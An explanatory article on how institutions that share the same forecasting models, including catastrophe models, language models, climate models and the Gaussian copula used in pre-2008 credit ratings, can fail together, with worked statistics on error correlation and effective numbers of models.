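# Correlated failures when many institutions rely on the same forecasting models

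## How one forecasting model can make many institutions wrong at once

A forecasting model is a procedure, usually a computer program, that turns data and assumptions into a statement about the future. Banks use such models to estimate how many borrowers will default, and insurers use them to estimate what a hurricane would cost them. Few institutions build every model they use, and competitors often buy the same one from a specialist firm or take it from a public agency. If that model is wrong, all of its users can be wrong on the same day and in the same direction. Joint failure means that many institutions are badly wrong at the same time because their forecasts depend on something they share.

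Catastrophe insurance is a current example of this dependence. Two commercial models of natural disasters, AIR and RMS, dominate in Bermuda, one of the world's largest markets for reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves). According to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025), half of the large commercial insurers it covers used only AIR in 2024, 36.7% used only RMS, and 13.3% used both. The share using both varies from year to year (28.6% in 2020, 30.3% in 2023), so the latest drop may mean little. The share holding licences for both models is a steadier measure, and it fell from 61.7% in 2020 to 34.8% in 2024. The Authority, which regulates these companies, warns that if the vendors' models underestimate losses, the capital of the whole industry may suffer. Insurers allow for some error by adding an average of 11.9% to the modelled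 loss, and 41.3% have developed a model of their own. An 11.9% margin would cover the shortfall from a model that was 10% too low, but not from one that missed half the damage.

Many institutions could be wrong at once even before computers. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) recalls that in 1693 a French fleet attacked an Anglo-Dutch merchant convoy that much of the marine insurance trade had covered. The underwriters had misjudged the danger together, and 33 of them went bankrupt.

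### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a recession therefore has an error of +0.7 if no recession comes and −0.3 if one does.

Suppose five forecasters predict that a storm will cost 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 million dollars, and it costs 120 million. Their average is 100 million, which is 20 million too low. Averaging removes the scatter around 100 million, which is random error that differs from one forecaster to the next. It leaves the 20 million of shared bias, an error that all the forecasters make in the same direction, and adding fifty more forecasters of the same kind would not reduce it. A set of forecasts combined into one is called an ensemble, and it improves on its members only to the extent that their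 errors differ.

The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) uses that score as its baseline for judging language models as forecasters. Even if ten models each have a good Brier score, those scores don't show whether all ten will fail together. Suppose two events both happen. Anna gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and Ben gave them 0.5 and 0.9, so each scores 0.13. Averaging their forecasts gives 0.7 for both events and a better score of 0.09, because Anna and Ben were weak on different questions. If Ben had given the same answers as Anna, he would still have scored 0.13, but so would the average.

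The same vocabulary applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can answer a question about the future with a probability. Forecasting systems of this type combine a base model, which is the general-purpose language model, with a harness, which is the program that searches for evidence, puts questions to the base model and combines the answers. Two products with different names may run on the same base model. The harness probably adds some variety, but it isn't obvious how much. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt (the wording of the request), and found that changing the prompt made even a single model's predictions vary somewhat. A harness also chooses the evidence, so its effect could be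 larger.

### Three links between a shared model and wider damage

A joint failure does more harm than the same mistakes would do separately only if the institutions depend on something in common, their errors are correlated, and their decisions are also correlated in a way that makes the mistakes compound.

In a hypothetical region, ten towns each order road salt in autumn. They all use the same seasonal model, which predicts that each will need 1,000 tonnes. The winter is hard and each needs 1,500, so every forecast is 500 tonnes too low. If only one town were short, a regional depot that keeps 2,000 tonnes for emergencies could cover the shortfall. But the ten towns together need 5,000 tonnes from it, so the depot can supply only four of them, and roads freeze in the other six.

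Now cut one link at a time:

- Only three towns use the model. The other seven rely on unrelated methods, and one of those also comes up 500 tonnes short. Four towns need 2,000 tonnes, which the depot has.
- All ten use the model, but its mistakes differ from place to place. Five towns order 500 tonnes too little and five order 500 too much. The second group sells its surplus to the first.
- All ten receive the same wrong forecast, but a local law makes seven of them hold 1,500 tonnes whatever the forecast. Three towns need 1,500 tonnes from the depot.

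A depot with 5,000 tonnes would also have been enough. The towns would still have made ten mistakes, but a delivery from the depot would have fixed each one.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), on artificial intelligence in finance, describes a scenario in which many banks rely on the same model components or data, which contain an unnoticed error. The banks misjudge the same risks, so they misprice loans and lend to the wrong borrowers. Several large banks then suffer losses at once and cut their lending to everyone else. The Bank compares this with the 2008 crisis, which a collective mispricing of risk helped cause. It stresses that such damage can occur even when each firm manages its own risks well, because a firm may have neither the information nor the incentive to consider what happens if all the others do the same.

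Spiro describes a similar sequence for language models, in which the models have systematic biases, different models share them, and the people who consult the models absorb them. But people who hold the same wrong belief may still act on it differently, or act in surroundings that correct them, so the third link should be treated as a separate step. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which language models choose for the shippers. The models agree to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether they keep agreeing depends on the market's institutions, since prices, capacity and ratings respond to the models' choices. This is only a simulation, but it shows that strong initial agreement may or may not last.

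A supplier outage is a separate danger, which the Bank of England treats as an operational risk. If a widely used service stops working, all its customers lose it at once. They know about the outage within minutes, but a shared forecast error can stay hidden until an event exposes it, while the institutions keep adding to their exposure.

### What institutions can share

The simplest way for institutions to share errors is to run the same model, as the insurers that use only AIR do. Institutions can also run different models on the same inputs, as weather centres do when they start from the same observations. They can build separate models by the same method, so that every model contains the same simplification. They can also share an incentive to agree. For example, an economist who fears being wrong alone may move a forecast closer to everyone else's, regardless of which model produced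 it.

These causes call for different remedies. Adding a second supplier helps when every institution runs the same model. It doesn't fix faulty observations that both suppliers use, and it does little about a simplification that both took from the same textbook. A new model also won't help if forecasters adjust its results to match the consensus.

Regulators have begun to distinguish some of the ways in which institutions' models can be alike. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests counting how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model and recording the models' design and sources of training data, since similarity in any of these may produce similar behaviour. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, acknowledges that such counts are proxies.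 Few of the authorities it surveyed collect any data on this, and it found little empirical evidence so far that correlations driven by artificial intelligence affect market outcomes. Artificial intelligence may also reduce these correlations. The Bank of England notes that better risk management could make forced selling less likely, and that investment products tailored to each client could make portfolios less alike.

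The danger depends on how often forecasters agree when they are wrong. Their overall agreement is a poor measure of it, because two excellent forecasters agree most of the time by both being right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, looking, for each pair of models, only at the questions both had answered wrongly. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. On average, the pairs did so about 60% of the time. These were exam questions with known answers, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to forecasting, but the method of comparing only wrong answers does.

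### Why institutions share models anyway

Institutions mostly have good reasons to share a model. It is often the most accurate available, so rejecting it for the sake of variety can mean worse forecasts. Sharing is also cheaper. The Bank of England notes that the most powerful language models need so much capital that only a supplier with many customers can justify building them. Supervisors also prefer results they can compare. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *2024 Year End Stress and Scenario Instructions* (2024) require insurers to name the vendor model and version behind each stress test, expressly for comparability. Finally, a well-known model is easier to defend if things go wrong, and regulation can strengthen this motive. The European Union's insurance rules, Solvency II, require certified risk models, and Heinrich and colleagues argue that these strict requirements have helped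 push insurers toward a handful of outside vendors.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) offers a more principled defence of having everyone decide by the same algorithm. Critics of this "algorithmic monoculture" compare it to planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. The paper argues that the analogy proves much less than they suppose. Using hiring as its main example, it argues that a single algorithm makes decisions more consistent and its faults easier to find, because outcomes trace back to one ranking. It finds that using separate algorithms does have an advantage in information when the shared one is about as good as each of them. But combining the separate algorithms into one ensemble for everyone to use would work at least as well, and often better. The paper leaves open whether this is practical.

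Part of their case depends on firms hiring for a fixed number of jobs. Correlated rejections then change which applicants go without a job, but not how many. The number of insurers that go bankrupt after a hurricane, or of towns that run out of road salt, isn't fixed, so shared forecasting errors can raise it.

Institutions can each make a sensible choice to use the same algorithm and all end up worse off, even without a sudden shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a common algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would give it a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, which can be worth more than the algorithm's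 extra accuracy. They prove that, under two fairly mild conditions on the errors in rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to choose the algorithm whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither used it. The result doesn't apply to an almost perfect algorithm or to institutions that don't compete for the same prize, which limits its relevance to forecasting.

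Heinrich and colleagues simulated an insurance industry in which firms were divided among one, two, three or four risk models. All the models were equally accurate, but each underestimated the danger in a different region. The team ran each arrangement 400 times, with the same catastrophes at the same times in every arrangement. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed, but large ones became less frequent as models were added. More than 10% of firms failed together 4,212 times with one model, 3,013 times with two, 1,981 with three and 1,561 with four. Using more models therefore spread the failures out without preventing them, which matters a good deal if an economy can absorb a few bankrupt insurers at a time but not the failure of a third of the industry. On this reasoning, an industry may gain from using several models even when one vendor's is the best.

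Heinrich and colleagues used a hypothetical world and did not fit it to data from any real market. They also built the models to be wrong in different places. A regulator would need to establish that real competitors' models also err in different places, and could not do so by counting vendors.

Four questions therefore apply to every real case. What did the institutions share? How were their errors correlated, and was this true all the time or only in extreme conditions? How were their decisions correlated, and what made the mistakes compound? What warning existed beforehand, and could anyone have acted on it? For the Bermuda insurers, only the first question is easy to answer. The licence figures don't show whether the AIR and RMS models would underestimate the same storm.

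## Measuring how far forecasters' errors depend on one another

To find out whether the AIR and RMS models would underestimate the same storm, a regulator could compare their errors over many past storms. The usual summary is the error correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two forecasters' errors rise and fall together. At 1, they always rise and fall together. At 0, they have no overall tendency to do so, and at −1 one rises whenever the other falls. A constant error does not affect the correlation, so if two models always predict 20 million dollars too little, the correlation will not reflect that shared bias, however much it costs the insurers.

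### How correlation limits the benefit of averaging

Suppose that n forecasters are equally good. The random error of each has a variance of s² (its average squared distance from its own mean), and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors then has two parts. The forecasters' own variances contribute ns², and the links between them contribute rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Turning the sum into an average divides its variance by n², so:

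variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For independent forecasters r is 0, which leaves s²/n. The effective number of models is how many fully independent models would reduce random error as much as the actual set does. Setting s² divided by that number equal to the expression above gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, which makes the limit here 2. If each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 million dollars, the average of ten forecasts is typically wrong by 3.2 million if their errors are independent and by 7.4 million if the correlation is 0.5.

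| Error correlation | Effective number of 10 forecasters | Ceiling, however many join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If errors are more strongly correlated for some pairs of forecasters than for others, the formula still holds with r as the average correlation over all pairs, provided the forecasters are equally accurate.

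Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem from a decision-maker's point of view. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on its precision tend to be "remarkably low". The value of each further source can also fall quickly. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a second forecaster cuts the variance of the average by 25%, but the tenth cuts the remaining variance by only 1%. A company that pays the same fee for each forecast would probably stop buying well before the tenth. Even unlimited forecasts of this kind can be worth considerably less to the decision-maker than knowing the truth.

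All of this concerns random error. If the forecasters also share a bias b, the expected squared error of their average is b² + s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, and adding forecasters does not reduce b². Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a clear case of this when they asked 15 language models to estimate unknown quantities. The models' overall biases were all upward, so the bias of their average was as large as the typical model's. If the biases had been independent, averaging would have reduced the bias by a factor of 3.9.

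A mistake can count as bias or as correlated error, depending on which forecasts one compares. Fortuna and Bertalanič also asked each model the same question many times. On any single question, the answers scattered independently around the model's average answer, but that average was wrong by a different amount on each question. Across the whole set of questions, the errors of two answers from one model therefore had a correlation of about 0.91, so thirty answers were only as informative as about 1.1 independent ones. An insurer facing one hurricane is like someone asking one question. The mistake that all the models make about that hurricane acts as a bias, even if it would look like random error in a record of a hundred storms.

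### What disagreement reveals

An error correlation requires outcomes, and for rare events there may be few. The disagreement between forecasters is visible immediately. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between disagreement and error:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − disagreement

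Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and the ensemble's. The proof starts from the fact that each member's error is the ensemble's error plus that member's distance from the ensemble. Squaring this and averaging over the members shows that their average squared error is the sum of the ensemble's squared error, the disagreement and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the distances above and below the average cancel.

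The five storm forecasts of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 million dollars can be used to check this relation. The storm cost 120 million, so the members' average squared error was 450. Their disagreement was 50. The difference is 400, which is the square of the ensemble's error of 20. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same relation for probabilities on yes-or-no questions. Anna and Ben each scored 0.13 and the average of their forecasts scored 0.09, a difference of 0.04 that equals their disagreement.

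Since disagreement is never negative, the ensemble is never worse than its average member by this measure, but it can easily be worse than its best member. The forecaster who predicted 110 million was 10 million too low, while the ensemble was 20 million too low.

Krogh and Vedelsby point out that when models disagree widely, some of them must be far from the truth. The ensemble's squared error can't be negative, so the members' average squared error must be at least as large as their disagreement. Close agreement doesn't show that the models are right, because they also agree when they all make the same mistake. Shifting all five storm forecasts down by 50 million dollars would leave their disagreement at 50 but raise the ensemble's squared error from 400 to 4,900. A regulator therefore can't infer anything about the shared bias of insurers' models from the fact that they agree.

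Variety can also reduce accuracy. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to reproduce a simple wave. They had 200 examples and held back a different 40 from each network, which gave the networks less to learn from but made them disagree more. The networks' combined output was about as accurate as when every network learned from all 200. In other experiments, holding back examples helped or hurt, depending on the set-up.

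### Counting independent climate models

Projections of future climate often average the results of many models, so climate scientists have tried to find out how many of these models are independent. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, examined 24 models from an international comparison that informed the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For each of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, wind and temperature, they mapped every model's errors by comparing its average climate for 1979–1999 with observations.

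The models had similar error maps. For winter rainfall, the correlation between each model's error map and the average of all 24 ranged from 0.52 to 0.81.

To turn such similarities into a number, Pennell and Reichler used a different definition of the effective number. They put the correlations between all pairs of models into a square table and calculated its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the models' total variation belongs to one of n separate patterns of error. With λ standing for the eigenvalues, the formula is:

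effective number = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If all the models are independent, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula gives n. If all are identical, one eigenvalue is n, the others are 0, and the formula gives 1.

The two definitions agree at these extremes but not in between. When every pair has the same correlation, the eigenvalue formula reduces to n / (1 + (n − 1)r²). Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 then count as 3.1 instead of 1.8. The results differ because the averaging formula takes into account whether the correlation is positive or negative, while the eigenvalue formula uses only its strength. For example, two forecasters with a correlation of −0.5 tend to make offsetting errors, so their average is as good as that of four independent forecasters, but the eigenvalue formula counts them as 1.6. For positively correlated models, the eigenvalue formula usually gives a higher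 count, which overstates how much averaging reduces random error. The averaging formula is therefore the better choice for estimating how much random error an average will retain.

Pennell and Reichler first removed from each map the part that matched the average error of all the models. The 24 models then counted as about 7.5 independent ones. A second method, based on how widely the correlations between distant places scatter, gave about 9. When they left the common error in, the eigenvalue formula gave only 3 to 4. That lower figure is the better guide to joint failure, since averaging can't remove an error common to all the models. With the common error included, the typical correlation between two models was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. At 0.4, the averaging formula gives an even lower figure of 2.4.

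Among the 24 models, pairs that came from the same research centre or shared computer code were the most alike. But when Pennell and Reichler dropped six such models, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Most of the similarity was therefore common to the whole field, which they attributed to shared ways of designing models. Their evidence concerns the average climate of the recent past. Models that share errors about past climate need not share errors about future warming, though Pennell and Reichler think it reasonable to suspect that they do.

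Other researchers have drawn family trees of the models. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by the similarity of their simulated temperature or rainfall. The groups reproduced many known relationships, such as a shared institution or atmospheric component. A 2013 sequel found that most of the next generation of models were strongly tied to their predecessors and argued that this interdependence "largely goes unnoticed". Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, used the published history of the code. They traced 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in the international comparisons, and sorted them into 12 main families.

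According to a summary of that work by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), models with shared code tend to project similar warming, and weighting the models by family lowered the estimate of how much the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Without such weighting, a family with many models can shift the average toward its projections through numbers alone.

Some similarity between models is harmless, however. In their review *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) note that all good models should resemble the real climate, and therefore one another. Two models that both use the correct equations for moving air are no less informative for sharing them. The important question is whether they make separate choices where observations leave room for doubt, and the answer can differ between rainfall and temperature,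 or between two regions. Abramowitz and colleagues conclude that a universal definition of dependence is unlikely.

As a general rule, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend taking one model from each institution, after removing near-copies submitted by different institutions. They would also keep any model that differs substantially from others at its own institution. This approach had worked about as well as more elaborate methods on an earlier set of models. The rule fits with Pennell and Reichler's result, although they found little gain from dropping related models. It stops one institution from being counted several times, but it can't remove a mistake that every institution makes. Abramowitz and colleagues also cite work in which an ensemble chosen only for its models' accuracy could do worse than one picked at random, because the selection ignored dependence.

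### The trap in yes-or-no forecasts

Even fully independent forecasters can have correlated errors, because their forecasts are all compared with the same outcome. Abramowitz and colleagues report an argument that the errors of independent climate models should have a correlation of 0.5. The real climate fluctuates by chance, and so does each simulation. A model's error is its own fluctuation minus the Earth's. If these fluctuations are equally large, half the variance of each model's error comes from the Earth's fluctuation, which is the same for all the models.

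With yes-or-no events the effect can be much larger. Suppose that every event in a set has a true chance of 50%, and that two forecasters each state that chance plus an independent mistake with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01). Most of their answers then fall between 40% and 60%. The outcome, coded 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.25, so each forecaster's error has a variance of 0.26, of which 0.25 comes from the shared outcome. The correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96, even though their mistakes are independent.

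By this measure, better forecasters look more dependent. If the standard deviation of their mistakes falls to 0.05, the correlation rises to 0.99. Two perfect forecasters, who always answer 50%, have a correlation of 1.

The effective-number formula is correct here but easy to misread. By this formula, the two forecasters are worth 1.02 independent ones, and averaging them reduces the variance of the error only from 0.26 to 0.255. But averaging halves the part that came from their own mistakes, from 0.01 to 0.005. The other 0.25 is chance, which no forecaster could have predicted. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models, but calculated those errors as stated probability minus outcome. They therefore include chance, and the correlation alone can't show how far the models shared mistakes.

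A better method is to replace the outcome with a strong reference forecast made at the same time. This could be the price in a prediction market or the average forecast of several superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Subtracting the reference from each forecast removes the luck of the outcome from the comparison. If the reference were exactly right, the deviations of the two forecasters in the example would have a correlation of 0.

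A real reference has mistakes of its own, and these enter both deviations. If they are independent of the forecasters' mistakes and half as large, they create a false correlation of 0.2. If they are equally large, the false correlation is 0.5, as with the climate models. The method can also miss a real correlation, because subtracting a reference that makes the same mistake as the forecasters removes that mistake from the deviations. For example, if two models and the superforecasters used as a reference all give a bank failure a 2% chance when the true chance is 20%, both deviations are zero and the shared mistake is invisible. The best reference is therefore accurate and draws on different information than the forecasters do.

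Another approach is to compare only wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did with exam questions. The larger of their two groups had 349 language models, which answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Every pair agreed more often than random choice would produce.

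Measuring how often two forecasters agree when both are wrong requires questions with at least three possible answers, such as which of six parties will win an election. On a yes-or-no question, two forecasters who are both wrong always agree. Random choice is too low a baseline for this measure, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and people who err choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two people who err independently will then agree in 54% of cases (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), well above the one-third expected from random choice. Part of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found could therefore arise even if the errors were independent. It still matters to institutions that act on the answers, because they can all make the same tempting mistake at once.

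Aitchison and colleagues measure the distance between two models' predicted probabilities. This distance can be calculated before outcomes are known, and luck in the outcomes doesn't affect it. But like the disagreement in Krogh and Vedelsby's relation, it can't distinguish two models that are both right from two that make the same mistake.

### Errors that coincide only in rare conditions

A single correlation averages over all the conditions in the record, most of them ordinary, but joint failure is mostly a concern in unusual conditions. Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme outcomes or errors to occur together. One way to measure it is the probability that one forecaster is badly wrong when another is. If the errors jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), that probability falls toward zero as the definition of "badly wrong" becomes stricter, for any correlation below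 1, but real errors may behave quite differently.

Suppose ten power companies each forecast the next day's demand with their own model. On 990 days out of 1,000, their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1%. On the other ten days, an unusual kind of cold spell, missing from every model's data, raises demand by 5%, so every company's forecast is about 5% too low, on top of its usual error. Over all 1,000 days, the correlation between two companies' errors is about 0.2. By the averaging formula, the ten models are worth 3.6 independent ones, which seems fairly safe even though all ten miss the same cold spells.

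A bad failure here means demand more than 3% above the forecast. Each company has one on about 1.1% of days. If one company fails badly, any other has an 86% chance of failing badly on the same day. If the errors followed a joint normal distribution with the same correlation and frequency of failures, that chance would be about 4%. On roughly eight of the ten cold days, all ten companies fail badly at once, so a neighbouring grid with enough spare power for two or three of them would be of little use.

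A record of past errors may not show that models fail together in cold spells. If cold spells strike at random, on about one day in 100, a 100-day record has a 37% chance of including none. The measured correlation would then be close to zero, and an analyst could reasonably report that the ten models are independent. A longer record helps only if conditions haven't changed over the period it covers.

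When there are enough failures, it is better to count them directly. Heinrich and colleagues recorded how often more than a tenth of their simulated insurers failed together. Kim and colleagues made a similar count for hiring by simulating 20 firms with the same job opening. Each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people randomly and independently.

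Some of the gap presumably reflects correct rejections, since 20 excellent recruiters would also have rejected applicants who were a poor fit for the job. The comparison with random rankings has the same weakness as the raw error correlation, because it counts agreement on the truth as dependence. A cleaner count would include only suitable applicants whom every firm rejected.

Such counts are rarely possible for institutions that forecast once a quarter. Ten years of forecasts give 40 errors, and a once-in-25-years condition will probably not have occurred in that time. The best evidence about joint failure may then come from examining how the models were built and asking which assumption, if false, would make all of them wrong.

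## Shared assumptions: credit ratings and the Gaussian copula before 2008

Before 2008, hundreds of billions of dollars of debt looked safe because of an assumption rating agencies made about how often mortgage securities would default together. These agencies grade debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's each rated between 85% and 95% of the securities concerned, and both used a correlation of about 0.3. Banks, insurers and investment funds relied on the resulting ratings, so when the assumption failed, they were all wrong at the same time.

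A credit rating is a forecast of default risk. AAA, the highest grade, means that default is extremely unlikely. BBB is near the bottom of "investment grade", the range that many cautious investors must stay within, and grades below that range are called "junk".

### How mortgages became AAA securities

A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans. A lender sells thousands of loans to a separate legal entity, which pays for them by selling investors securities in layers called tranches. Borrowers' payments go to the top tranche first, so losses start at the bottom. Suppose a pool of $100 million has a bottom tranche of $5 million, a middle or "mezzanine" tranche of $15 million and a senior tranche of $80 million. If defaults cost $8 million, the bottom tranche loses all $5 million, the mezzanine tranche loses $3 million and the senior tranche loses nothing.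 The lower tranches pay more interest because they are riskier.

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) does the same with other debts, such as company bonds or loans. From the late 1990s, banks also built CDOs out of tranches of mortgage-backed securities. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2011) explains why these mortgage CDOs were attractive. A bank could pool BBB tranches from many mortgage securities and sell new tranches backed by that pool, most of them rated AAA. AAA securities pay less interest than BBB ones, and the bank kept most of the difference. Sales of mortgage CDOs grew from a little over $20 billion in 2001 to $308 billion in 2006.

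Making AAA securities out of BBB ones is reasonable if the BBB ones default independently, because very few will then default at the same time. If they all default together, the pool is as risky as a single BBB security. The rating agencies therefore needed a model of how defaults cluster.

### The Gaussian copula, step by step

A Gaussian copula is a function that uses a normal distribution to join separate probabilities, such as each borrower's chance of default, into a joint distribution. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, developed the first Gaussian copula model in finance between 1987 and 1991, for pools of company loans. According to *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), he had almost no data on how companies default together, so he used the most familiar mathematical form, the normal distribution.

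The simplest version works as follows:

1. Each borrower has a hidden score, equal to √r × m + √(1 − r) × e. Here m is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of any two borrowers then have a correlation of r.
2. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold. If each has a chance p of default, the threshold is Φ⁻¹(p), the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For a 5% chance it is −1.645.
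3. In a given state of the economy, only luck still varies. In a very large pool luck averages out, so the share of borrowers who default equals each borrower's chance of default in that state:

default rate = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(p) − √r × m] / √(1 − r) )

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets.

If each loan in a pool has a 5% chance of default, and the economy is in a state so bad that only one in a hundred is worse (m = −2.33), the formula gives a default rate of about 12% for a correlation of 0.05 and about 33% for a correlation of 0.3. Assuming that lenders recover nothing from defaulted loans, a senior tranche that absorbs losses only beyond the first 20% of the pool loses nothing at the lower correlation, but at the higher one it absorbs losses worth 13% of the pool, which is 16% of the tranche's own value.

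| | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default rate in the 1-in-100 bad state | 12% | 33% |
| Loss on the senior tranche in that state | none | 16% |
| Chance that the senior tranche loses anything | about 1 in 9,000 | about 1 in 23 |
| Default rate in a middling state (m = 0) | 4.6% | 2.5% |

The average default rate is 5% in both columns. The last row shows that ordinary years have fewer defaults when the correlation is higher, so a lender who has seen only ordinary years could easily mistake a dangerous pool for a safe one.

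### How one number reached so many institutions

All three main rating agencies largely moved to Gaussian copula software for rating CDOs, S&P in 2001, Fitch in 2003 and Moody's in 2004. Each wrote its own program, but all three used the same method, and the two larger agencies assumed nearly the same correlation.

A person who had worked on these models told MacKenzie that S&P first chose a correlation of 0.3 for companies in the same industry, partly because it reproduced the ratings of an older and simpler procedure. S&P then used 0.3 for mortgage securities, which had defaulted too rarely to support a reliable estimate. Moody's started from its own past rating changes, which gave 0.22 for subprime securities (those backed by loans to people with poor credit histories), and added 0.1 if two securities were of similar age. Fitch used about 0.55, though differences in its software may have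 cancelled the effect of the higher figure. By 2006, Fitch rated only about 15% of CDOs.

At the time, a correlation of 0.3 looked cautious, because an analysis of losses on pools of American mortgages from 1995 to 2002 had found an average of only 0.06. But house prices rose almost continuously in those years and the only recession was mild, so the data included no period when mortgages across the country failed together.

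The 0.3 assumption reached investors through credit ratings, which often worked as rules. MacKenzie cites a count of more than 100 US federal laws and 50 regulations that incorporated credit ratings, and a survey in which 74% of American fund managers had to observe a minimum rating for their purchases. Bank regulators also let banks hold much less capital against highly rated securities. A fund manager or a bank could therefore act on the assumption without knowing about it. Even some firms that managed mortgage CDOs had no correlation model of their own. They could download the agencies' software and check whether a planned CDO would get its AAA rating.

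This dependence also removed an older safeguard. Traditional buyers of BBB mortgage tranches often examined the individual loans for up to a week and could insist on changes to the pool. By 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of newly issued BBB subprime tranches, and their managers often had less than a day for the analysis and had to buy something to earn their fees. MacKenzie thinks it plausible, though not proven, that this loss of scrutiny encouraged reckless lending, in which case the ratings contributed to the defaults they failed to predict.

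### Counting diversification twice

The agencies rated a mortgage CDO in two steps. One group rated the mortgage securities without a copula. It checked whether each tranche would survive a default rate modelled on past disasters such as the Great Depression. A different group then entered those ratings into the copula software, which treated the mortgage securities much like corporate bonds.

A company bond carries a lot of risk specific to the company, and pooling many bonds reduces it. A mortgage security already pools thousands of loans from all over the country, so the main risk left is one that all such securities share, such as a nationwide fall in house prices. Pooling the securities again hardly reduces that risk. In the simplest version of the copula, with very large pools and a single economy, identical tranches of different pools would default in exactly the same states of the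 economy, so the correlation between them would be 1.

Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tested this out of curiosity. They applied Vasicek's model to the underlying mortgages and worked out how often pairs of BBB tranches would default together. The correlation was about 0.8. But mortgage CDOs were not their responsibility and they knew their method was crude, so they never wrote up the result.

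A senior tranche is much riskier if the correlation is 0.8 rather than 0.3. Suppose each BBB security in a CDO has a 2% chance of default. In the 1-in-100 bad state, the formula gives a default rate of 18% with a correlation of 0.3, so a tranche that absorbs losses only beyond 20% loses nothing. With a correlation of 0.8, 52% of the securities default and the tranche loses about 40% of its value. One of MacKenzie's interviewees thought that even assuming a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage tranches unprofitable to create.

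### How the ratings performed

MacKenzie compares the default rates that S&P's software assumed with what happened to American subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Original rating | Assumed default rate over three years | Actual default rate by July 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

The AAA tranches of the mortgage securities mostly avoided default, although the agencies downgraded many of them. CDOs made from the BBB tranches did far worse. An "event of default", a contractual trigger that usually means heavy losses, occurred in about 30% of the mortgage CDOs issued in 2005 and more than 80% of those issued in 2007.

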